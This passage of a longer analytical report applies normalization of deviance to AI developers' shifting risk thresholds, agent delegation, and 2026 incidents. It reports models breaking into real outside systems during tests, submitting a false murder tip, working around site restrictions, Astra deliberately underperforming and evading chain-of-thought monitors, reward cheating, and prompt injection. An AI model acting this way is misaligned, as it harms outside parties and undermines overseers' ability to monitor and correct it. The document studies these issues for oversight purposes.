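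A few of the 33 papers did look at people at work. Naweed and two colleagues observed and interviewed train drivers, and found that their interpretation of signals had shifted over time to keep trains moving faster. On some journeys the drivers routinely passed one cautionary signal after another. In an interview study, experienced pilots said they had got used to flying in bad weather, and they took more risks than less experienced pilots. These findings are evidence that people normalize risks in organizations that are still operating, although each study had only 28 participants.

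CU Denver Business School's *Study examines why organizations repeat big mistakes* (2016) reports that Chandler, Haunschild and Polidoro used the two shuttle disasters to develop a theory that firms focus on safety after a crisis, then gradually forget it as other goals compete for attention. They tested the theory on data from the pharmaceutical industry, which is an improvement over relying on the cases that inspired it. But a general loss of attention to safety does not show that any particular limit should have stayed where it was.

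Bogard and colleagues, whose paper on the oil and gas industry is among the 33, state that shortcuts rarely lead to serious safety problems and often help a company meet its targets. If they are right, an overseer who challenges a drifting limit will usually have no harm to point to, and one who waits for harm will approve almost every step. The overseer has to argue from the lack of evidence for the change and from how far the limit has moved in total.

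## How AI developers have revised their risk thresholds

Several AI developers publish safety frameworks, policies that state which capabilities or risks trigger which safeguards. The old versions are still public, so anyone can compare the current thresholds with the first ones, just as an auditor could have compared later maintenance rules for the airliner's tail screw with the original manual.

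The first frameworks appeared in 2023. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*, the evaluation group now called METR helped Anthropic, the developer of Claude, write its Responsible Scaling Policy that September. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, published its Preparedness Framework in December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

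All three companies have since rewritten these documents. One fair defence is that the early thresholds were guesses. OpenAI called its thresholds "speculative" in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) and said it would keep refining them. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, thezvi, an early outside reader, found the document "very vague" and its Critical thresholds too high.

### OpenAI's 2025 revision

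In 2023 OpenAI tracked four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and a model's ability to act on its own. It planned to rate each model twice on a scale of low, medium, high and critical, once without safeguards and once with them. OpenAI could deploy a model only if its rating with safeguards was medium or below, and could develop it further only if that rating was high or below.

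The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) kept the High and Critical levels and dropped the second rating. The table lists the main changes.

| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 | Reason OpenAI gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment | Risk with safeguards must be medium or below | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Repeating capability tests on a safeguarded model was a flawed method |
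| Critical cyber capability | Attacks on unknown flaws "across all software projects" | The same in "many hardened real-world critical systems" | None specific to this change |
| Critical capability in AI research | Fully autonomous research, such as finding a twofold gain in computing efficiency | A superhuman research agent, or progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months | Self-improvement is a distinct risk that needs its own tests |
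| Self-replication | Critical if a model can survive and copy itself with minimal instruction | A research topic without a threshold | Accounts of how harm would occur were not mature enough |
| Persuasion | Four risk levels | Left to other policies | Did not fit the criteria for severe harm |
| Less careful rivals | No provision | OpenAI may adjust its safeguards | A rival could raise the risk and limit what OpenAI's safeguards achieve |
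| Safety drills | At least yearly | Given lower priority | Continuous testing would be more durable |

The new cyber threshold was stricter than the old one, because a model could break into "many" systems much sooner than it could break into all software, which is hard to imagine. OpenAI also required safeguards during large-scale internal use against misaligned models, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic welcomed the attention to internal use but complained that OpenAI had not said how confident it had to be in its safeguards, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

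Other changes loosened the limits. A model that independently found a twofold gain in computing efficiency could have counted as Critical in 2023, but the 2025 threshold is far higher. The change to self-replication affects human control most directly. The 2023 version would have required OpenAI to stop developing a model that could survive and copy itself until safeguards had lowered the risk, whereas the 2025 version does not require a halt for that ability alone.

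The new deployment rule is harder to classify. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests can score low on a capability test even if a determined attacker could get the answers out of it, so OpenAI had a good reason to distrust the second rating. But outsiders could have asked to see that rating, and they have less to check when the company instead judges that its safeguards are sufficient.

Three of OpenAI's 2025 thresholds use fixed baselines that will not shift as AI tools improve. At the High level, OpenAI compares the help a model gives with biological and chemical weapons to what was possible with the tools available in 2021. It also compares the boost a model gives its researchers to their 2024 baseline. At the Critical level for self-improvement, it compares the pace of progress to that of 2024.

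Some of the dropped risks have since returned. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025, five months after OpenAI had removed persuasion. In May 2026 OpenAI listed manipulation and loss of control in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to comply with new laws. The framework described most of its levels for loss of control as exploratory and had no detailed levels for manipulation.

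### Adjusting to less careful rivals

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's revision divided safety experts. One new clause let the company change its safeguards if another developer released a High or Critical model without comparable protection. Under the clause, the change must not meaningfully increase overall risk, OpenAI must announce it, and OpenAI's safeguards must remain stronger than the other developer's.

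Anthropic and Google DeepMind had added similar clauses before OpenAI did. In October 2024 Anthropic reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. In February 2025 Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether other developers adopted them.

The first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. The third version, from February 2026, no longer required it to pause alone. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

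This argument is strongest for misuse. Criminals who can already plan cyberattacks with a rival's unguarded model gain little from a second one. The argument is weaker for loss of control, because every powerful model is another chance for something to go wrong. If two developers each run a model with a 2 percent chance per year of escaping human control, and the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one escapes in a given year is almost 4 percent, nearly double the risk from one model.

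OpenAI's first condition could also become a moving reference. If the company treated a 5 percent increase in overall risk as too small to matter, and measured each adjustment from the previous one, five such adjustments would raise the risk by 28 percent. The duty to announce each adjustment helps protect against this, since outsiders could calculate the total increase.

But rivals can influence OpenAI's decisions without any announcement. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, judges whether the safeguards for each release are sufficient. Under the 2025 framework, the group considers the risk that other companies' models already create. The three conditions do not apply to this part of the judgment.

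### What "Critical" was supposed to mean

OpenAI's first framework included a hypothetical case that resembles what happened in 2026. In it, staff discover a better way of prompting a model and forecast that cyber risk will reach Critical within six months, once a new model finishes training. OpenAI then stops training that model until safeguards can hold the risk at High. A qualified outside auditor, if one is available, confirms this before OpenAI does any work that would take the model to Critical.

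The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework required the company to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The document described controls for High models but none for Critical ones. OpenAI said it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had one.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was developing. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of evaluations, whereas the imagined case had allowed six months to prepare.

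| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After a July security incident | Paused some training of its newest models for two weeks |
| August 7 | Paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules |
| August 18 | Kept its largest planned training run on hold and said it would revise the framework |
| August 28 | Restarted a large training run |
| September 1 | Rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
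| September 3 | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

In the July incident, other OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the stricter rules that followed. OpenAI isolated risky work from the internet and used automated monitors to check Astra's reasoning and actions whenever it used tools. OpenAI expected staff to pause the work if they could not show within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. The monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the activity being monitored. A significant number of Astra projects were still on hold on August 18.

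### Whether OpenAI followed its own rule

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow development until the right safeguards were in place. The framework's actual wording was "halt", but OpenAI stopped only the work on Astra that failed to meet its new rules.

OpenAI can argue that this was enough. The rule required a halt only until OpenAI had specified Critical safeguards, and the new security rules might count as specifying them. On August 7 the company also had not yet confirmed that the model was Critical.

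OpenAI weakened this defence by deciding what the Critical standard was after it had a model that needed to meet it. Eleven days after the announcement, the company was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). When it released Astra in September, it still used the cyber threshold from April 2025. The update OpenAI had expected to make before reaching this level was therefore late, although the company had never firmly promised one.

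The rating itself was cautious. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that experts gave the model a goal and left the research to it. In 29 hours Astra broke out of a browser that lacked some of its usual protections, and it needed 12 more hours to defeat the official release. It also found and exploited a flaw in a hardened operating system within 12 hours. But Irregular, a security company that tested the model separately, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges. OpenAI could have cited those results as a reason to avoid the Critical label.

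OpenAI's case for releasing Astra relied on several layers of safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model refused 91.5 percent of the cyber requests in a set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions), compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol went after forbidden targets in 56 percent of trials and Astra in none. OpenAI later added to the system card that seeing no failures in such tests does not establish that a model is reliable.

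One safeguard, the monitors, had become weaker. They depend partly on reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling that text and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being caught, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks undetected.

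OpenAI openly reported the decline in Astra's monitorability, but its 2025 framework set no minimum for how well people must be able to monitor a model. The Frontier Governance Framework comes closer to setting one, with a level for models that can "reliably" evade detection, but it doesn't define "reliably" with a number. Reviewers could therefore compare the next model's monitorability with Astra's instead of with a fixed limit, and find only a slight further decline.

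The 2023 rules might have allowed Astra's release. They limited a model's risk after safeguards, although Fortune summarized them as a promise never to release a model above medium risk. With its ordinary safeguards, Astra completed only 2.4 percent of tasks that involved creating a working attack, compared with 92 percent with special access for vetted defenders. The 2023 framework explicitly accepted restricting a model to trusted users as a possible safeguard. Whether Astra would have passed depends on how the safeguarded model would have performed against the most determined attackers, which the old rating was supposed to measure.

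OpenAI's leaders made the final decision on Astra's release, acting on a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group. The leaders appoint the group's members and can overrule it, though a committee of the board oversees the leaders. NASA had a similar arrangement when Michael Griffin launched STS-121 over two officials' objections, but OpenAI has not reported any such disagreement about Astra. The release is now a precedent, and reviewers could start comparing later models with Astra instead of with the written standard.

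### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. Such a speed-up could leave people less time to test each model and correct mistakes before the next one arrives. The threshold applies if the company observes or expects the speed-up.

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic declared in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Taken alone, this is the opposite of what happened with the O-rings, because the company acknowledged a danger without waiting for full proof.

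However, five days earlier, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speedup to AI's help with the research. In a separate review, METR found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

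Both statements can be true, because models may have sped up research considerably without reaching the level in the policy. But by relying on expectations, Anthropic avoided saying whether current models were already close to that level. The August report matters more for detecting drift, because a company that underestimates how fast it is moving may apply its threshold honestly but too late.

METR could make its estimate because Anthropic gave it internal data. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean that outsiders have to trust METR's reading of evidence they cannot see. METR had helped write Anthropic's first policy, which might have made it a lenient reviewer, but its criticism of the August report is some evidence that it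 was not.

In September, OpenAI found that Astra did not meet even the company's High threshold for self-improvement, which requires a boost equal to giving every researcher a skilled engineering assistant. It based this largely on test tasks such as finding bugs in research experiments. The two companies reached different results, but these do not conflict because their thresholds differ. Still, estimating the pace of progress directly, as METR does, could reveal an acceleration that separate tasks would not show.

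### Signs of learning and signs of drift

The table applies the timing test described earlier, setting the main decisions beside the events that preceded them.

| Decision | Reason given | What had just happened |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic adds a clause on rivals, October 2024 | Its own added risk would be small if a rival were already creating the danger | A year of experience with the first policy |
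| OpenAI revises its framework, April 2025 | Stronger models, faster releases and more experience | The Chinese developer DeepSeek had released a strong open model in January |
| Anthropic drops its promise to pause alone, February 2026 | The least careful developers would set the pace | Rivals were advancing, and no US federal law required them to pause |
| OpenAI tightens security, August 2026 | More capable models make internal testing riskier | The Hugging Face break-in and Astra's test results |
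| Anthropic declares its research threshold met, November 2026 | Expected progress | METR's estimate of faster progress |

OpenAI's response in August 2026 looks most like learning, because it followed new evidence of danger and took time and computing power. Anthropic's decision in February looks most like a response to competition, but the company made the change openly and in one step. That makes it closer to Griffin's public acceptance of risk than to the slow, unacknowledged drift of the shuttle years. The 2025 revision followed both new evidence of danger and competition, and it made some criteria stricter and others looser.

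Barkett and colleagues argue that AI laboratories show all the conditions for normalization of deviance. Companies compete to release models first, which creates production pressure. They treat the lack of disasters after earlier releases as evidence that the next one is safe. Safety teams may be unable to get their concerns to the people who decide on releases, and the companies write and enforce their own limits. Barkett and colleagues also think AI developers are in a worse position than NASA or Boeing, because AI developers face together the mechanisms that appeared one at a time in the older cases.

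That last comparison is doubtful, since production pressure, false reassurance and structural secrecy were all present at NASA before Challenger. The claim that the burden of proof has moved to those who urge caution also fits Astra poorly. OpenAI treated the model as potentially Critical because it could not rule out the danger, whereas managers the night before the Challenger launch demanded proof that the joint would fail. The argument about self-enforcement is stronger, because OpenAI wrote the threshold, tested the model, defined the safeguards and decided that they were sufficient.

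Barkett and colleagues concede that "consistency is not proof". They also acknowledge that AI developers know far more about this kind of failure than NASA did at a comparable stage, but doubt that awareness is enough while the same pressures remain.

Alternatively, the frameworks may never have restricted the companies much. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) found that the second version of OpenAI's framework called for evaluating only a small minority of AI risks and allowed the chief executive to deploy very dangerous systems. The 2023 version already let OpenAI's leaders decide without the advisory group, so the chief executive's power did not result from drift. Astra's release shows that OpenAI may take expensive precautions even without a guarantee, but not that it would do so again if the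 precautions cost more or a rival were further ahead.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, object to companies setting risk thresholds at all. They write mainly about military AI, but their argument applies more widely. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis and thought that in a democracy, technical experts should estimate a risk and let society decide how much is acceptable. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people.

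OpenAI's thresholds contain no comparable number. The 2025 framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but sets no maximum acceptable probability for it. The wording changed between 2023 and 2025, but readers cannot calculate how much more or less risk OpenAI was prepared to accept.

A limit set by a public body could still change. The NRC repeatedly relaxed its limits for ageing reactors, but because those limits were numerical, reporters could later calculate how much they had changed.

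## How human control over AI agents can shrink in practice

The thresholds in developers' safety frameworks mostly concern what a model can do, so people can let a model do more without it crossing a threshold. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions such as running programs or filling in web forms. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) argues that an agent's autonomy can be a deliberate design decision instead of an automatic result of greater ability. It defines five levels by the user's role, from an operator who directs the work to an observer who only watches. People can also drift from one role to another by changing a setting or by no longer reading what they approve.

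### The argument for gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and government without any AI system seizing power. It argues that these institutions serve people reasonably well because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because the institutions need people's work. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes, and whose soldiers can refuse orders, cannot ignore what those people want.

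If AI systems did most of the work, the second reason would disappear and the first would weaken. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them. Competition would drive the change, because a company that insisted on close human supervision would lose business to one that did not. Companies and workers would also stop investing in skills they expected AI to replace, which would make the change harder to reverse.

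Governments might not protect people from an economy that no longer needed them. Citizens who lived on state payments would depend more on the state, which would have less need of them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. Companies that grew rich on AI could also spend money on lobbying and on shaping public opinion.

Many of the steps that reduce human control would look like improvements. Kulveit and colleagues describe a "relative" form of disempowerment in which the economy grows, crime falls and public services work better, while people have less and less influence over any of it. In the "absolute" form, people can no longer secure basic necessities.

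Much depends on whether votes and property would still give people influence once nobody needed human labour. Retired people keep both, but they live in societies that still rely on other people's work, so their position is weak evidence about a society that no longer needs human labour. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they also assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. If the loss of jobs and tax revenue caused enough turmoil to stall AI development, the decline in people's influence might stop partway.

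Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring human influence separately in each area:

- **Economy:** AI's share of economic output, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make, and how much money they spend without supervision.
- **Culture:** how much widely read or watched material people create, and how common close relationships with AI systems become.
- **Politics:** the complexity of legislation, as a rough sign of whether people can understand it, and the role of AI in courts, policy and security forces.

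They acknowledge that many of these systems have no external reference point to measure them against. They also do not settle how to tell helpful assistance from harmful displacement, or at what level the loss of influence becomes critical. An overseer could therefore record the trend accurately for years without knowing when to object.

### Who is watching

The organizations that now monitor AI developers each see part of this. Companies' own safety teams test models and monitor agents working inside the company, while METR examines developers' claims from outside. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* rated the rigour and the evidence behind Anthropic's claims in a February 2026 risk report, including a claim about what Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do, and did not use its most severe rating. This kind of review can show that a company's argument is weak, but the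 company chooses which claims to make.

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. The EU AI Office supervises developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) requires companies that sign it to assess risks including loss of control, but leaves them to define and justify their own criteria for accepting a risk.

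None of these organizations appears to have published a limit on how much control people may give up. OpenAI has come closest with its levels for loss of control, most of which it describes as exploratory. The levels concern what a model might do to evade its overseers, so a company could hand most of its decisions to a perfectly obedient model without reaching any of them.

### How much people delegate

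Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analyses millions of interactions with the company's models, many of them through Claude Code, its programming agent. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. Users can switch to automatic approval, and they can interrupt the agent while it works.

According to Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, a study found that Claude users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20 percent of the time, and those with 750 sessions used it more than 40 percent of the time. According to jc-aiwiki's notes on the same study, interruptions also increased with experience, from 5 percent of turns to about 9 percent. (A turn is the work Claude does between one user message and the next.) Experienced users seem to approve fewer individual steps and intervene more often when something looks wrong.

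Interrupting an agent when necessary, instead of approving each action, can be a sensible way to supervise a competent assistant. But people lose the chance to stop each action beforehand, and may step in after the agent has deleted a file or sent a message. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, short enough to watch, but the longest turns grew quickly. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to over 45.

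Automatic approval rose smoothly and did not jump when Anthropic released new models, so changing habits probably explain much of the rise. The text of the study, reproduced by The Greek Courier (2026), describes a steady accumulation of trust, but also gives a more ordinary explanation, that people adjust the default settings to their taste as they get to know the product. Cautious people may also give up on the product sooner, leaving a more trusting group among those with 750 sessions.

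Anthropic concluded that users give its models less freedom than the models can handle, partly because METR had estimated that a model could succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person about five hours. That estimate measures ability and does not show that the model will stay within its instructions for five hours.

Resilient Cyber also reports that users approved 93 percent of the actions Claude Code asked permission to take. This figure alone cannot show whether users were paying attention, because a careful reviewer and a bored one could both approve 93 percent. Suppose 5 of every 100 requests are harmful. The careful reviewer might reject those five and two harmless ones, while the bored reviewer might reject seven at random and let nearly all the harmful ones through.

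Delegation has gone further inside Anthropic. The company reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90 percent of its code contributions in September, and that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. An engineer who spent one hour a day reviewing code in 2024 would need more than 45 hours a day to review today's output with the same care. People must therefore be reading much of it less closely or leaving it to automated checks. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes one such check in OpenAI's programming tool Codex, which can pass the final approval of some actions to a second AI agent.

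In a September 2026 post, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February, with people supervising. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind this estimate. If the company switches to a newer rating model, part of any later change in the estimate may come from the new rater, unless the new model also rescores the old work.

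The trend outside Anthropic is similar, but the evidence is weaker. In a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic reports that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with signs of agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025. This shows that agents are more widely used, but not how closely people check the agents' work.

### When less checking is justified

People may check a machine less as it proves reliable. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh asked volunteers to monitor an automated system in a flight simulation while doing two other tasks. Volunteers whose system was consistently reliable caught far fewer of its failures than those whose system varied in reliability. When monitoring was their only task, volunteers did well. People usually use AI agents so that they can do other work,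 and the danger may therefore be greatest when they supervise an agent while doing that work.

Recent evidence points the same way but is less direct. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people who use generative AI at work. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and those with more confidence in their own skill reported more. The survey asked people about their own habits at one point in time, so it cannot show that anyone's checking declined.

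People may also lose the skill that checking requires. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations that doctors at four Polish centres carried out without AI, before and after the centres introduced it. The doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of examinations before and 22.4 percent after. This was not a randomized experiment, so other changes at the centres could explain part of the decline. But if the result holds up, a doctor who switches off the AI is a weaker safeguard than a doctor was before the AI was introduced.

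Checking an agent less can still be reasonable. An agent best earns trust on a narrow task it has done many times, where somebody would notice an error and could easily undo it. The number of successes needed depends on how often the agent will act and how bad an error would be. If people have checked 1,000 actions and found no serious error, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the serious error rate at about 0.3 percent, with 95 percent confidence. At 10,000 unchecked actions a day, that would allow up to about 30 serious errors a day. A company might accept this for spelling corrections in internal documents but should not accept it for payments.

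An agent's good record is much weaker evidence of reliability when the model or the task has changed, or when somebody may be trying to deceive the agent. The record also stops growing once people stop checking. After that, a lack of reported errors may only mean that nobody is looking for them, so it isn't evidence that a company can check even less.

### Trusting output that an attacker can change

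The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's concept to this problem in a December 2025 essay, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, which Willison (2025) quotes. Rehberger argues that companies treat language models' output as reliable when it is not. A model may ignore instructions or lose track of context. Attackers can also hide commands in a web page or e-mail that the model reads, a technique called prompt injection.

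Companies nevertheless let such output trigger actions with real consequences. Usually nothing goes wrong, and they relax their precautions or drop human review because, in Rehberger's words, "it worked last time." He thinks they mistake the absence of a successful attack for good security.

The argument rests on a clear original standard, since security engineers have long taught that a program should never trust input from strangers. It is also statistically strong, because millions of uneventful sessions in which nobody attacked the agent are little evidence of how it would behave under attack, just as the shuttle's warm launches were little evidence of how it would perform in a cold one.

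Rehberger's evidence is weaker on whether companies have come to believe that the practice is safe. Some may know the danger well and accept it to avoid falling behind. Willison worries that nobody will care about the vulnerability unless a case of serious economic harm makes headlines.

### Models that acted on outside systems

In 2026, models repeatedly acted on real systems without permission. Axios reported in *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) that Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic announced three incidents on July 30 and in August found a fourth, which had happened in January.

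All four cases happened during hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. The instructions said Claude had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 real systems installed. An internal research model broke into a company's system and stopped when it realized the system was real. Fortune (2026) reported that none of the organizations affected in the first three cases had noticed before Anthropic told them.

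On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the internet during one of the institute's own tests. The testers had deliberately given it internet access. An oversight body can evidently cause the kind of event it is supposed to detect.

On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The police learned of it 81 days later, on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). They found that the website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. This was a near miss, since the tip could have diverted a murder investigation if the spam filter hadn't happened to catch it.

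### How Anthropic classified them

Anthropic's description of these events changed over ten weeks, and so did its restrictions.

| Date in 2026 | How Anthropic classified the events | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| July 30 | Closer to operational failures | Paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models, and briefly its own |
| August 31 | A security failure and two alignment problems | Resumed the tests under stricter rules, with no internet access by default |
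| September 9 | Misalignment, more severe than before but not of a new kind | Added tests for these behaviours and gave METR access to investigate |
| October 9 | For the newly disclosed cases, mostly "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping | Suspended live internet access for internal evaluations |

The first classification relied heavily on what the models had written while they worked. They had often called the internet a simulation, and Anthropic took these statements as sincere. In a fuller assessment on September 9, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims on that basis. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident, with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but generally continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic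 concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured finishing the task, and had acted recklessly.

Anthropic began with the more comfortable explanation and gave it up after investigating. The opposite happened during Columbia's last flight, when the foam strike lost its "out of family" status without any analysis to justify the change. Anthropic's first explanation still spread. An entry dated September 1 in the OECD's public database of AI incidents, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), attributes the break-ins to misconfigured test environments. Databases that rely on a developer's first report will often repeat its first classification.

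The statement that the incidents were not a new kind of misalignment deserves more caution. Anthropic had reported milder forms of the same behaviour in earlier models, including Mythos Preview, which had recklessly searched for users' credentials. At NASA, problems labelled "in family" got less attention. The statement has not yet had that effect at Anthropic, which called the incidents serious and investigated them at length. However, Anthropic admitted that its checks before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

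Reviewers could also let their standard slip by judging newer models against an earlier model instead of a fixed rule. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 case in a simulation, that model took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs, while two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30 percent. That is a large improvement, but each of those runs still broke the rule that a model should never attack a system outside its exercise. Anthropic described the lower rate as still concerning.

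### Whether the limit narrowed or widened

On the whole, Anthropic's response narrowed what it accepted. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that before July it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It then built a monitor that blocks attempts to escape, ends the task and alerts a person. It also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. The October suspension went further, covering internal evaluations in general and not only those involving hacking. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reported that the suspension followed cases in which Claude had submitted real forms and worked around websites' restrictions.

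These measures take time and computing power, so they are better evidence of learning than a statement of concern. But they apply mainly to tests and training, while customers' agents continue to work on the live internet, with safeguards that the models in the hacking exercises lacked. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic had slowed some of their work but that neither was stopping. A suspension can also end without an announcement, and whether this one proves to be a lasting change will depend on what Anthropic requires before it restores access.

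Anthropic's August account includes a small example of standards slipping. Automated monitors flagged training environments in which a model could earn rewards by cheating, but human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the flags as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic had been creating environments faster than it could vet them, a common form of production pressure. It froze changes for about a month in April, flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in use, and reinstated them only after repairs. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

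Automated reviewers had a different weakness. Anthropic tested whether new monitors that read a model's reasoning would have caught the summer's incidents. They would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the monitor also accepted the model's written insistence that everything was simulated. Similarly, in the Davis-Besse case, NRC analysts relied on the operator's account of the reactor's lid. Anthropic's new monitors that block actions as they happen did reliably catch the behaviour.

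### How an oversight body could drift

No oversight body is known to have relaxed its criteria because of these events. To see how one could, suppose a body oversees a company's agents under the rule "no unapproved action on outside systems".

The first round follows the same five steps as the shuttle decisions. The signal comes when an agent testing a web tool submits a form on a stranger's website. The oversight body acknowledges the danger by opening a case. Engineers find that the agent's instructions didn't prohibit submitting the form, correct them, and learn that the website discarded the submission. The body closes the case, noting that any visitor could have done the same, and the agents go back to work. Each decision is sensible, but the note sets a precedent for later cases.

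| Round | What an agent does | Why reviewers accept it | Criterion they now apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | No unapproved action on outside systems |
| 1 | Submits a form on a stranger's website | Any visitor could have done so | None that goes beyond what a visitor can do |
| 2 | Uses a password it found to read a supplier's files | It changed nothing | None that alters an outside system |
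| 3 | Changes a supplier's settings to finish a task | The supplier restored them in ten minutes | None with material impact |

In round 3, reviewers compare a brief change of settings with the file reading they accepted in round 2, and it seems only slightly worse. The last rule thus replaces the first, though nobody proposed that change. The written rule may stay the same, as it did with the shuttle's foam, if staff learn which cases are worth reporting.

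The last criterion, material impact, depends partly on luck and on what the victim notices, whereas the first, acting without approval, depends on the agent's conduct, which someone can usually check in the logs. The false murder tip would not have counted under the last criterion, because the spam filter caught it. The organizations in Anthropic's hacking cases did not know that anything had happened, so the body could not have relied on them to report an impact.

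If an oversight body stopped counting unapproved actions that had no material impact, its statistics could improve as the problem grew. It might log 40 anomalies in the first year, when agents took 40 unapproved actions, but only two in the third year, when they took 400 and two had material impact. The company could present this as a 95 percent fall in incidents.

By then the burden of proof has also shifted. The company originally needed approval before an agent touched an outside system, but now anyone who wants to stop an agent has to show that it did material harm. The company can also argue that requiring approval would slow its agents down while its rivals' agents worked freely. Kulveit and colleagues expect this kind of pressure because the incentive to get around a restriction grows with the value of the work it prevents.

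### What differs from the shuttle

Overseers of AI have some advantages over NASA's reviewers. They can rerun an incident with one detail changed, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, while NASA could not repeat the Challenger launch in warmer weather. They can also search far more old records. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other case as severe. Outsiders can do this only if the company gives them access. METR's agreement with Anthropic lets Anthropic employees share confidential information with METR's investigators. It runs for eight weeks, with an option to extend.

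Unlike an O-ring, an AI model may behave differently when it is being tested. In Anthropic's simulations, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, so the company was unsure how far the results applied to real systems.

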